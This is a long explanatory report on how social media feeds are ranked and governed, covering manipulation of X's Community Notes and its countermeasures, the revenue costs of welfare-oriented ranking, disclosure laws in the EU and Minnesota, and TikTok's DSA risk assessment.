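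Among notes on X with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, 7.0% could cross the threshold for display with fewer than ten added ratings. The figure rises to 10.7% if the accounts adding the ratings can reach the more extreme viewpoints found among real raters. Notes that the algorithm had already scored as unhelpful could not be pushed over the threshold this way. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30.50, nearly all of it for ten prepaid phone numbers, because X requires each rater to verify a phone number.

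They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For each note, the algorithm in effect fits a line to ratings plotted against raters' viewpoints, and the note's score is the line's height at viewpoint zero. Suppose every rater so far has a viewpoint of −0.5 and has given the note a 1. If someone at −1 then gives it a 0 ("not helpful"), the line tilts upward to the right, and its height at zero increases.

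These figures describe the core algorithm without X's other defenses. X looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar patterns, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. An attacker who has prepared accounts on both sides can easily meet the last requirement, but reusing those accounts on many notes makes the attacker more likely to get caught. A note that gets displayed through fraudulent ratings also attracts new raters, who may vote it back down.

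After this research, X added another defense. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which of their accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to roughly $3,000. That estimate comes from a cost model rather than a test against real attackers, and four of the seven researchers work for X.

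### Suppressing notes, and the limits of reputation

Suppressing a whole category of accurate notes takes more accounts. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes from one side, the system displayed none of that side's helpful notes, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or selective about which notes they rated, as few as 5% could be enough. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues put the number of people rating notes each month at 605,000, so 5% would be about 30,000 accounts.

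A small group of raters could have a large influence if its members rated enough notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, removed the ten most active raters from X's data and reran the algorithm. Of 152,565 displayed notes, 4,587, or 3%, were no longer displayed. These raters may have done nothing wrong, and some notes may have dropped out only because they had fewer ratings. But the most active raters were more partisan than the rest.

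X's older defense is to weight raters by reputation. According to the Community Notes documentation, the system gives more weight to raters who are good at identifying which notes people with different views will find helpful. The version that Truong and colleagues tested ignored raters who matched the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. This filter worked well until about 12% of raters were voting down every helpful note. Beyond that point, their votes changed the final verdicts, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

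Honest raters can also start aiming for a good reputation. In September 2022 X began to base people's eligibility to write notes on how often their ratings matched the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that raters on the minority side then moved toward the majority. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

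Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this drop as strategic conformity. But it would also appear if raters had become fairer to notes from the other side, which is what X wanted. Twitter also got a new owner in October 2022 and began admitting many more contributors, and these changes could also have caused the drop. Early users shifted more than newcomers, which supports strategic conformity, but the study can't rule out the other explanations.

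One proposal is to trust raters whose ratings are consistent, whether or not they agree with the majority. This reportedly predicts ratings better in past data, but it might be a poor defense against the attack by Selvam and colleagues. The fake accounts in that attack choose whichever rating is closest to the model's prediction for them, so they would probably look unusually consistent.

Reports, blocks and dislikes are easier to abuse, because anyone can use them on any post. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of people who reported tweets to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit how much these signals count. Others have explored trust scores for individual users, which would determine whether a report lowers a post's ranking immediately or sends the post to a human reviewer.

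A bridging feed that scores the text of posts may be especially easy to game, because a writer can add a few compassionate phrases to an attack and leave the rest unchanged.

### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

| Countermeasure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying accounts that draw negative reactions from varied users | Tested at Facebook | Survey measures of quality shifted by more than 2% |
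| Removing a harmful weight | Used at Facebook | No loss of engagement when angry reactions counted for nothing |
| Checking scores against requested ratings | Used at X | A cost model only |
| Keeping some survey answers out of training | Used at YouTube | No accuracy figures from YouTube |
| Trusting consistent raters | Proposed | Better predictions on past data |
| Capping each rater's activity | Proposed by Nudo and colleagues | None |
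| Rotating survey questions | An idea | None |

Platforms already combine several metrics, which helps more when the metrics' errors differ. If four predictors each correlate at 0.2 with true value and their errors are unrelated, their average correlates with it at 0.38. The top 1% of posts ranked by that average would then be 1.01 standard deviations above the mean in true value, compared with 0.53 using one predictor. If the predictors correlate at 0.5 with each other, the figure is only 0.67. MSI also combined many signals, but their errors can overlap, because an argument about race can raise comments, reactions and reshares at once.

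Limits on weights protect against a single signal overwhelming the rest. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook had multiplied the scores of live videos by as much as 600, and lowered the maximum to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook did not cap the scores themselves, which weakened the penalties for harmful posts. If a viral post has 100,000 points and an ordinary one has 2,000, a 90% penalty still leaves the viral post with 10,000, five times as many as the ordinary one.

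Rotating survey questions would make it harder for teams and creators to tune their work to one wording. But because answers depend so much on wording, a company could mistake the effect of a new question for a change in its feed. It could avoid this by asking one random group of users the old questions and another the new ones at the same time.

An audit metric is one that the company measures but never optimizes. YouTube's held-back survey answers are a limited version, because they test whether the model predicts star ratings correctly, not whether a highly rated video was good for the viewer. To test the latter, a company needs to ask a different question and give someone the authority to stop a launch when the answers get worse. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 were an early warning about MSI, but two years later a proposed fix still had to avoid substantially reducing MSI.

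## What welfare-oriented ranking costs in revenue and growth

Companies often weaken or reject a remedy because they expect it to cost them money, but researchers disagree about how often it would. On one view, platforms have already found the ranking that earns the most, so any further gain for users would reduce revenue. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) lean toward this view in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, concluding that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxic posts and raising engagement.

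The other view is that companies are stuck on short-run metrics and overlook changes that would help both them and their users. Cunningham and colleagues, four of whom worked at Pinterest or LinkedIn, see much unrealized potential in signals other than engagement, and attribute the slow progress to technical barriers such as scarce data. The long-run reversals at Facebook and YouTube support this view, because in both cases the results of a short test were misleading about what was good for the company.

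### From minutes to dollars

A feed's advertising revenue is the product of four quantities:

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Suppose a new ranking cuts time spent across Meta's apps by 1%, while ads per minute and the price per ad stay the same. Meta would then lose 1% of its ad revenue, or $631 million a quarter. If its costs didn't change, its operating income of $13.0 billion would fall by 4.9%.

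Both assumptions can fail, and the answer changes a great deal when they do.

| If time spent falls by 1% and… | Change in quarterly ad revenue |
|---|---|
| ads per minute and prices stay the same | −$631 million |
| the lost minutes carried half the usual number of ads | −$315 million |
| people see 2.9% fewer ads | −$1.8 billion |
| the price per ad rises by 1% because fewer slots are for sale | About zero |

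The third row uses the ratio of lost ads to lost time on Facebook from the toxic-content experiment described below. The fourth row is the hardest to predict. In the quarter used here, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, so price contributed more to its growth than volume.

When users spend less time on a platform, the company can also make up for it by showing more ads per minute. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, argue that users are less sensitive to the number of ads than they would be to a charge in money. If they are right, a platform could recover some of the cost of a better feed this way, and users would see more ads in exchange for the improvement.

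### Hiding toxic posts

The best evidence for a trade-off comes from an experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran in the summer of 2022. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension only recorded what they did for the first two weeks, then also hid toxic text from 391 of them, chosen at random, for the next six.

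A classifier scored each post, comment and reply for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the extension hid anything above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means about three in ten human raters would call the text toxic, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion. The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms sent, usually within half a second, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap.

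Asterisks mark changes that are significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not count ads on YouTube.

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9.2%* | −1.5% | −6.8%* |
| Ads shown | −27%* | −5.7% | – |
| Ads clicked | −19%* | −20%* | – |

On Facebook, the number of ads people saw fell about three times as much as the time they spent, so an estimate based on time alone would have missed about two-thirds of the loss in ads. Facebook places ads between the posts in its feed, and people in the treatment group scrolled through about 25% fewer posts.

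The researchers had no access to the platforms' financial records, so they estimated the lost revenue by multiplying the lost ad views by average market prices, $6.72 per thousand views on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter. The estimated loss was $440 across all users over the six weeks. At those prices, each person's lost ad views were worth about 1.6 cents a day.

A platform that hid toxic posts itself might lose less, because it could retrain its ranking to find replacements that people like. The extension deleted posts after the platform had chosen them, and the platforms' algorithms did not adjust. The sample was also small, and under a stricter statistical method the overall fall in engagement is significant only at the 10% level, although the evidence for a fall on Facebook is stronger.

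Toxicity itself evidently draws people in. In a separate survey experiment that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also note that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources, in the 2020 experiments with Meta, did not reduce time spent, which suggests that interfering with a tuned feed does not always lower engagement.

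That doesn't mean people are better off seeing toxic posts. The survey also asked how much participants would need to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, but profanity made no clear difference. People can dislike insults and still be unable to resist reading the replies to them. Hiding toxic posts also made participants' own posts less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, which benefits people outside the experiment.

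Two of the researchers later worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where time spent fell on Facebook and rose on X across the five algorithms combined. The two experiments suggest that a more civil feed reduces the time people spend on Facebook. The evidence for Twitter is mixed, because hiding toxic posts there did not significantly change time spent but lowered an overall index of engagement by 0.03 standard deviations.

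### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a 2020 Facebook test, based on an internal summary. Engineers asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad, and moved those posts down the feed. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The summary described the results as good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach."

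In the second version, Facebook demoted a larger set of posts but pushed each of them down less. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds. Sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change. A company spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

Both sides can cite this episode, because the strong version reduced sessions while the weak version apparently benefited users without reducing them. But a small change would appear to have no effect on sessions even if Facebook had already tuned its feed perfectly for them, because near a maximum the loss grows roughly with the square of the change. If a full-strength demotion reduced sessions by 0.4%, a half-strength one would reduce them by about 0.1%, and an ordinary test could easily miss a loss that small.

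Even if the first view is right, then, a company at its commercial optimum could make modest improvements at almost no cost, and only large ones would be expensive. Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell or how long the first test ran, so the loss might also have faded eventually, as it did at YouTube.

Days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight in Facebook's news feed to a score for the quality of news publishers. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

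### What companies told investors

Facebook has once said publicly how much user time it was willing to give up. Fox Business' *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2018) records Zuckerberg telling investors, weeks after he announced the turn to "meaningful social interactions," that changes made in late 2017, mainly to video recommendations, had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The changes also contributed to a loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada. The 5% figure does not include the effect of the larger change to the feed that followed.

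The executives argued that the lost minutes had brought in relatively little revenue. Facebook earned less per minute from passively watched video than from browsing posts, where there is room for more ads. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, said the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative." Quarterly revenue had risen by 47% from a year earlier, with 4% more ads and a 43% higher average price. The share price dipped and then finished 1.3% higher in after-hours trading, according to Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after news feed changes* (2018).

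Revenue might still have grown faster without the changes, and executives have reason to sound calm on an earnings call. Facebook's user and revenue growth slowed in the second quarter of 2018. MarTech's *As Facebook user and revenue growth slows in Q2* (2018) notes that the company did not name the new feed among the causes, so whether the feed contributed is unclear.

According to Forrester's *The Facebook And Twitter Q2 Earnings Story*, Twitter told its shareholders that summer that it was putting "health initiatives" ahead of product changes that might have raised usage. Twitter's statement didn't include an estimate of how much usage it might be giving up. Pinterest has published results for sessions and active users from its experiments with rewards for lasting engagement, but not for revenue.

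Subscription services track engagement even when they don't sell ads, because people who stop watching tend to cancel. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modeled the viewing of two million Netflix users to estimate how simpler recommendations would affect engagement. They estimated that returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would reduce engagement by 4%, and recommending whatever is most popular would reduce it by 12%. They call these losses economically large but don't give a dollar amount.

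### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Change in use | Change in the intended benefit | Evidence on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding toxic posts (Facebook) | Time −9.2% | Toxicity of users' own posts −30% | Estimated from ad prices |
| Demoting "bad for the world" posts, strong version | Fewer sessions | Fewer objectionable posts | None |
| The same, weak version | No loss found | A smaller reduction | None |
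| Less passive video (Facebook, 2017) | Time −5% | – | Executives' statements |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Time −7% on Facebook, +11% on X | Polarization −0.027 sd | None |
| Ranking by survey answers (Kuaishou) | Watch time +0.5% | Satisfied answers +0.5 to +0.9% | None |
| Chronological feed (Facebook, 2020) | Time −20% | No change in polarization | None |
| Demoting tabloid-style videos (YouTube) | Watch time −0.5%, later recovered | – | None |
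| Rewarding lasting engagement (Pinterest) | Weekly active users +0.1% | – | None |
| Ranking for later purchases (Alibaba) | – | – | Sales +0.36%, measured |
| Hidden like counts (Instagram) | – | Negative comparison −2% | Revenue −1%, measured |
| Time limits that users choose | Time on six services −16% | Well-being +0.04 sd, not significant | None |

Only Alibaba and Instagram measured financial effects, and Instagram's figure is imprecise. The financial effect of hiding toxic posts was estimated, not measured. The remaining evidence covers only time, sessions or active users, which can be poor predictors of revenue, as the conversion above shows.

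The largest losses come from switching off the ranking or helping people to use an app less, and a company can hardly avoid the second kind because reduced use is the goal. The largest gain in use is the 11% rise in time on X in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but time on Facebook fell in the same experiment. The gains that companies found with survey predictions and long-term rewards are much smaller, and even these may make the methods look better than they are, because companies mostly publish results for changes they launched and rarely launch a change that loses users. The outside experiments have the opposite bias, because researchers with a browser extension can't retune the rest of the feed to recover lost time.

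### Rivals, advertisers and courts

A company that acts alone may also send its users to competitors. In the toxic-content experiment, people who had toxic content hidden from their feeds spent a total of about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three treated platforms. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day, a rise of 22%, on 38 other sites where nothing was hidden. Most of the increase was on social media such as Reddit. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the lost time went to rivals.

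Suppose two platforms each get 60 minutes of a person's day, and a platform that filters out toxic posts loses 6 minutes, 4 of which go to the other. If only one platform filters, it ends up with 54 minutes and its rival with 64. If both filter, each loses 6 and gains 4, ending up with 58. A platform therefore loses three times as much time by filtering alone as it does when both filter, but each still keeps more time by not filtering, whether or not the other does. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) concludes from the shift to other sites that platforms may be investing too little in moderation. Meta's settlement addresses the same problem with a clause that ties stricter limits to its rivals' terms.

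Competition could also reward the better feed if people noticed and wanted it. The experiment gives little sign of this, since participants with the filter did not value keeping the extension for another month significantly more than the control group did. But only about half answered that survey, so it could have missed a real difference.

Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators and app stores among platforms' reasons, besides retention, to care about quality. Advertisers seem to exert less pressure than one might expect. Many worried about appearing next to offensive posts after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the average price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers respond little to toxicity, although an average price doesn't show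 how many advertisers left. Apple and Google could do more damage by removing an app from their stores, but Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate what that threat is worth.

Lawsuits have become the largest expense to weigh against the revenue from engagement-based ranking. In October 2025, Meta warned investors that the youth-related trials scheduled for 2026 "may ultimately result in a material loss," The Independent reported. A year later, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) listed billions of dollars in settlements among the main burdens on the company's profit, alongside spending on AI. Meta had settled the states' case over children in the quarter the article covers, though the settlement total may include other claims.

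By the simplest conversion, $1 billion in settlements costs Meta as much as losing 1.6% of its users' time for one quarter. But a settlement is usually paid once, while a lasting 1% loss of time would cost about $2.5 billion every year. Avoiding lawsuits would justify that loss on its own only if Meta expected them to cost about $2.5 billion a year.

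## Laws and voluntary releases that disclose what a system optimizes

When a remedy would cost money, a company can reject it without anyone outside finding out. Much of what the public knows about such decisions at Facebook comes from leaked documents and lawsuits. Disclosure laws would make some of this information routinely available. They don't change how a feed is ranked, but users, journalists and regulators can press a company more effectively if they know what it has tuned its feed to do.

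How much they learn depends on what the company has to publish. In the invented feed with the hiking photo and the insulting political post, the photo ranks first only if a reply weighs less than 5.25. The table lists four hypothetical disclosures about that feed, from least to most revealing.

| What the company publishes | Example | What outsiders still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Main ranking parameters | Likes, replies and hides matter, and replies count for more than likes | Whether a reply weighs 8 or 4 |
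| Weights or code | A like weighs 1, a reply 8 and a hide −10 | Why a reply weighs 8 |
| Metrics for approving launches | Teams launch changes that raise the number of comments | Whether those changes help users |
| Results of experiments | At a reply weight of 4, comments fell by 3% and "worth your time" answers rose by 2% | Effects that the company didn't measure |

### Main parameters under EU law

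Article 27 of the DSA requires only the first kind of disclosure. Platforms must set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. They must also give the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance (text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The article covers all online platforms, not just the largest (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It does not cover search engines or require a platform to list every parameter, according to the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded*.

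*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) objected to the draft law because it was unclear what a "main parameter" is. In a feed, it could be the user's watch history, the predicted chance of a like, the weight on that prediction, or the goal that led engineers to choose the weight. Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples. A platform could list all of these without revealing what it is trying to maximize.

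The duty to give reasons for the weights might also require platforms to name the metric they optimize. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which finds similar duties in two other EU laws, on platforms' dealings with businesses and on consumer protection, takes the wording to imply that human reasoning lies behind the weights. But Meta has described an automatic search that can tune the settings of Instagram's Explore page. If such a search sets a weight, it chose that weight because it raised some goal metric, so an honest explanation would have to name the metric.

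Early compliance was limited. Reviglio and Fabbri's *Navigating the Digital Services Act* found that Instagram and TikTok published their explanations on separate pages linked from their terms, which may not satisfy Article 27. This is probably the lesser problem, since users might not see explanations buried in the terms either, a concern raised on Verfassungsblog. More importantly, neither platform let users adjust the parameters it described. Users could filter out keywords or switch to a feed without profiling, but they could not, for example, tell Instagram to give less weight to watch time. Article 27 requires an accessible control only for options that a platform says it offers, so it gives companies little reason to offer more.

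Published explanations can also be wrong. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou) examined the reasons TikTok gave users for individual videos. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recounts that TikTok told accounts that had never left a comment that they had "commented on similar videos," and gave this reason for 34% of the videos it showed them. *Beyond the Checkbox* adds that the law doesn't define "most significant" or "plain and intelligible language," so platforms and their auditors set their own standards.

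### What Meta describes

Along with a list of inputs for Facebook's feed, Meta publishes the predictions it uses most often, sorted into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable to someone. It says the top group tends to affect the order of posts most often. Meta lists the predictions within each group alphabetically and gives no numerical weights. It says the influence of each prediction varies with the person and the post.

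The top group includes the chances that a user will click on a post, share it or spend time viewing it. The second group includes the chance that the user will find the post worth their time. A reader can infer that predicted survey answers generally influence the feed less than those forms of engagement but, without numbers, can't tell how much less.

The description focuses on posts from friends, groups and pages that a user follows, so it reveals less about posts recommended from elsewhere. Meta also gives less detail about the signals it uses to demote problematic posts, to make those signals harder to evade.

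### What X's code reveals

In January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and ads X recommends, and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X published the code on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

X had already released ranking code in 2023, but readers can learn less from the 2026 release. AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license* explains that the 2026 version drops nearly all hand-written rules and relies on a model that learns from users' engagement. Anyone who reads code can see what a hand-written rule does, but a trained model's behavior depends on what it has learned from data. Without the model X actually runs and the data it processes, a reader can see that the software predicts replies but not which posts it predicts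 will get them.

Weights are also hard to interpret without data on the probabilities they multiply. X's weights are 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. If the model gives an ordinary post a 5% chance of a like and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.0023, less than a tenth as much. If the chance of a report were 1 in 1,000, the report would subtract 0.234, more than nine times what the like adds.

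Still, the code has let outsiders check the company's claims. For example, the 15-fold boost for replies on friends' posts looks much smaller in the code. Summaries of the code can be unreliable too. X's documentation lists 15 predicted actions, but there are 19 according to a guide to the May 2026 version (dicemanorama, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell from the published code which metrics X uses to approve a change, or whether X's servers run that code. Community Notes is far more open, because X publishes the ratings as well as the code, so outsiders can rerun the algorithm. Researchers studying X's main feed have had to recruit users and record what those users see.

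### Minnesota's law and its neighbors

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) took effect on July 1, 2025, and requires much more than the EU does. Under its disclosure section, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), platforms must explain publicly how they assess the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how they weight those assessments against other signals in ranking. They must also publish how many notifications they send, including at night.

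Another provision requires a platform to report time spent and the amount of each type of interaction at eight points in the distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th. These figures would reveal extreme use that an average hides. On a platform with 100 million accounts, only the 100,000 heaviest users exceed the 99.9th percentile for time spent.

The most ambitious provision requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. Platforms must report each version's effect on how much users viewed or engaged with content that they call high or low quality, that fits or conflicts with their stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. If a platform runs 10,000 experiments a year and none has a real effect, about 500 will still show a statistically significant change in any one outcome by chance, so critics and companies could both find results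 that support their case.

The law does not require companies to disclose how an experiment affected retention, time spent or revenue, or which metric decided the launch. Outsiders might learn that a change led people to see more low-quality posts without learning what the company gained from it.

A 2026 bill would fill that gap. According to track.mn's *HF3980*, it would require platforms to publish the metrics they use to evaluate the teams that design their algorithms. Platforms would also have to test design changes against a holdout group for at least 12 months, publish the results each year and have an independent auditor check them. Twelve months is long enough to detect a recovery like YouTube's, but perhaps not a reversal as slow as Facebook's.

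The bill would also require platforms to disclose weights, but only in four groups by importance. In the invented feed, a reply would rank between a like and a hide in weight whether it weighed 8 or 4, so the published groups would probably look the same either way. Track.mn shows no action on the bill after its referral to a House committee in March 2026.

Minnesota did pass a different amendment that year. Starting in July 2027, *Chapter 111* requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages. It also prohibits infinite scrolling and feeds based on personal information for children aged 15 or younger.

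NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the 2024 law the day before it took effect. No judge had ruled by late April 2026, according to MPR News (2026), and NetChoice's case page still listed only the complaint in July (NetChoice, 2025). A separate NetChoice suit concerns Minnesota's mental health warnings on social media.

California's best-known transparency law, AB 587, dealt mainly with content moderation rather than ranking. Mondaq's *X'ed Out* reports that X challenged the law and that a settlement in February 2025 blocked part of it. A later California law, SB 976, restricts addictive feeds for minors and requires platforms to publish how many minors use them and which settings they choose. NetChoice has challenged that requirement, according to EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta (CA Addictive Feeds Law)*.

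China's rules on recommendation algorithms take another approach. Reviglio and Fabbri describe how Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, shows users the interests it has inferred about them, such as "traditional snacks," and lets them remove an interest or change how much it counts. Instagram and TikTok lacked this control, but it doesn't show users what Douyin is trying to maximize.

### Does disclosure change anything?

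Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence that transparency affects retention. One platform at their workshop reported that telling users "person X also clicked Y" increased retention, engagement and exploration of new content. It attributed the gain to the social nature of the message, so the result is probably weak evidence about the effect of publishing a ranking formula. An internal Facebook review from 2021 noted that the media and the public had generally received the company's "Why Am I Seeing This" feature well, but this does not show that the feature changed how people used the feed.

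Retention is also the wrong test for a law meant to change what companies do. The studies of Article 27 mostly check whether companies published what the law requires, and nobody appears to have compared a platform's ranking before and after it had to disclose its parameters. Such a study would be difficult, because platforms change their feeds constantly and the DSA imposed many other duties around the same time.

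The better evidence comes from disclosures of data and internal results. X added a defense to Community Notes after research by Selvam and colleagues. Some of those researchers worked for X, so the company might have acted anyway, but outsiders have used the same public data to find other weaknesses. In the states' case against Meta, jurors saw how few users had adopted Take a Break, and Meta later agreed to stricter limits for teenagers. The threat of a verdict surely influenced Meta more than publicity did, but a list of main ranking parameters would not have revealed the low adoption.

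### Gaming, trade secrets and compelled speech

Making algorithms public could help bad actors, as Paul Taske of NetChoice argues in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). The attack on Community Notes, for example, relied on published code and ratings. But keeping an algorithm secret does not prevent people from gaming it. BuzzFeed and political parties in Europe worked out what Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking rewarded by watching which posts did well, years before the weights leaked.

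The risk also depends on what a company reveals. A spammer who knows the exact score at which a filter removes posts can write posts that fall just below it, but would gain little from knowing that a product team aims to increase daily active users. Meta follows the same logic when it describes its engagement predictions in more detail than its demotion signals, although this also makes the demotions harder for outsiders to check.

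NetChoice also contends that Minnesota is taking companies' trade secrets without compensation. Taske told the Star Tribune that the law requires companies to disclose their specific algorithms, but the statute requires an explanation of certain weights, not code. X has released its code under a license that lets others reuse it, which suggests at least one company doesn't regard its code as its main advantage. Experiments are more sensitive, because a rival could copy a successful change without running the failed tests that led to it. Minnesota limits this problem by requiring disclosure only of effects on quality, preferences and rule-breaking content. Delaying publication could reduce it further.

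NetChoice also objects to the cost of compliance, complaining that a single state is demanding data from around the world. The statute does require statistics on all of a platform's account holders, not just those in Minnesota. Attorney General Keith Ellison replies that companies have been testing addictive features on residents "effectively in secret."

Whether the law survives could depend on the constitutional objection. NetChoice argues that ranking posts is an editorial judgment protected by the First Amendment, and that the state can't force companies to explain it or pressure them to change it. In its complaint about the warning labels, NetChoice (2026) cites two 2024 decisions in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against compelled speech in California laws, including one in X's challenge to AB 587.

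The same court, however, refused to block SB 976's restrictions on addictive feeds, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, and noted that the Supreme Court had not declared every algorithmic feed to be expression. This ruling weakens the claim that ranking is always editorial, but it only partly answers the objection to disclosure, because a company's written explanation of a feed is speech even if a feed that follows users' clicks isn't. These rulings also don't bind the court in Minnesota, which is outside the Ninth Circuit.

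Minnesota's requirement that companies disclose usage statistics seems easier to defend than its requirement that they explain how they judge quality, which is closer to requiring an opinion. NetChoice calls the law's terms vague, and Jane Kirtley, a media law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that such challenges have succeeded before. The 2026 bill's requirement to publish product teams' metrics might withstand a challenge better, since it covers facts that companies already record for their own use.

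## EU risk assessments, audits and researcher data access

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest services in Europe to look for harm and reduce it. This goes further than disclosure, because a company can disclose how its feed works without changing it. The duty applies to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, decides which services qualify, investigates them and can fine them.

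### The yearly cycle

Each of these services must identify the "systemic risks" that arise from its design or use. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider whether its recommender system makes any of these risks worse.

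| Article | Who acts | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | The company | Identifies and rates the risks | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them |
| 35 | The company | Takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them | Once it has identified a risk |
| 37 | An auditor the company pays | Checks compliance and gives an opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative | Every year |
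| 42 | The company | Publishes the risk report, the audit and its response to the audit | Within three months of receiving the audit |
| 40 | National regulators and the company | Give researchers access to data | When researchers apply |

None of these articles prohibits ranking by watch time or any other metric. Article 35 lists testing and adapting the recommender system as one possible measure. Companies choose which measures to take, as long as they are effective, and also choose how to evaluate their effectiveness. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that the reports and audits don't address whether companies are keeping their users safe.

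### How TikTok rated its own feed

In its 2025 report, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos may harm their well-being even if each video follows the rules. It calls this "Concentrated Content." TikTok also acknowledges that recommender systems may contribute to extended use.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok rated the risk. The company rated the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, at medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. Because that category also covers dangerous challenges and social comparison, a reader can't tell how much of either rating comes from the recommender.

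TikTok's main countermeasure is dispersion, which means spacing out videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. The report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works.

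Even a measure aimed at the right videos could mislead. Suppose someone watches 200 videos in a day, 50 of them about dieting.

| Possible measure of success | Without dispersion | With dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken run of diet videos | 8 | 1 |
| Diet videos seen that day | 50 | 50 |

TikTok could accurately report that it had eliminated runs of similar videos even if a viewer still saw 50 diet videos a day. Which number matters more depends on whether the harm comes from uninterrupted runs or from the total. A company that reports only on runs is assuming, in its own favor, that the harm comes from them.

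*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review of a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing these users with everyone else would let TikTok measure how much the changes reduced repeated exposure.

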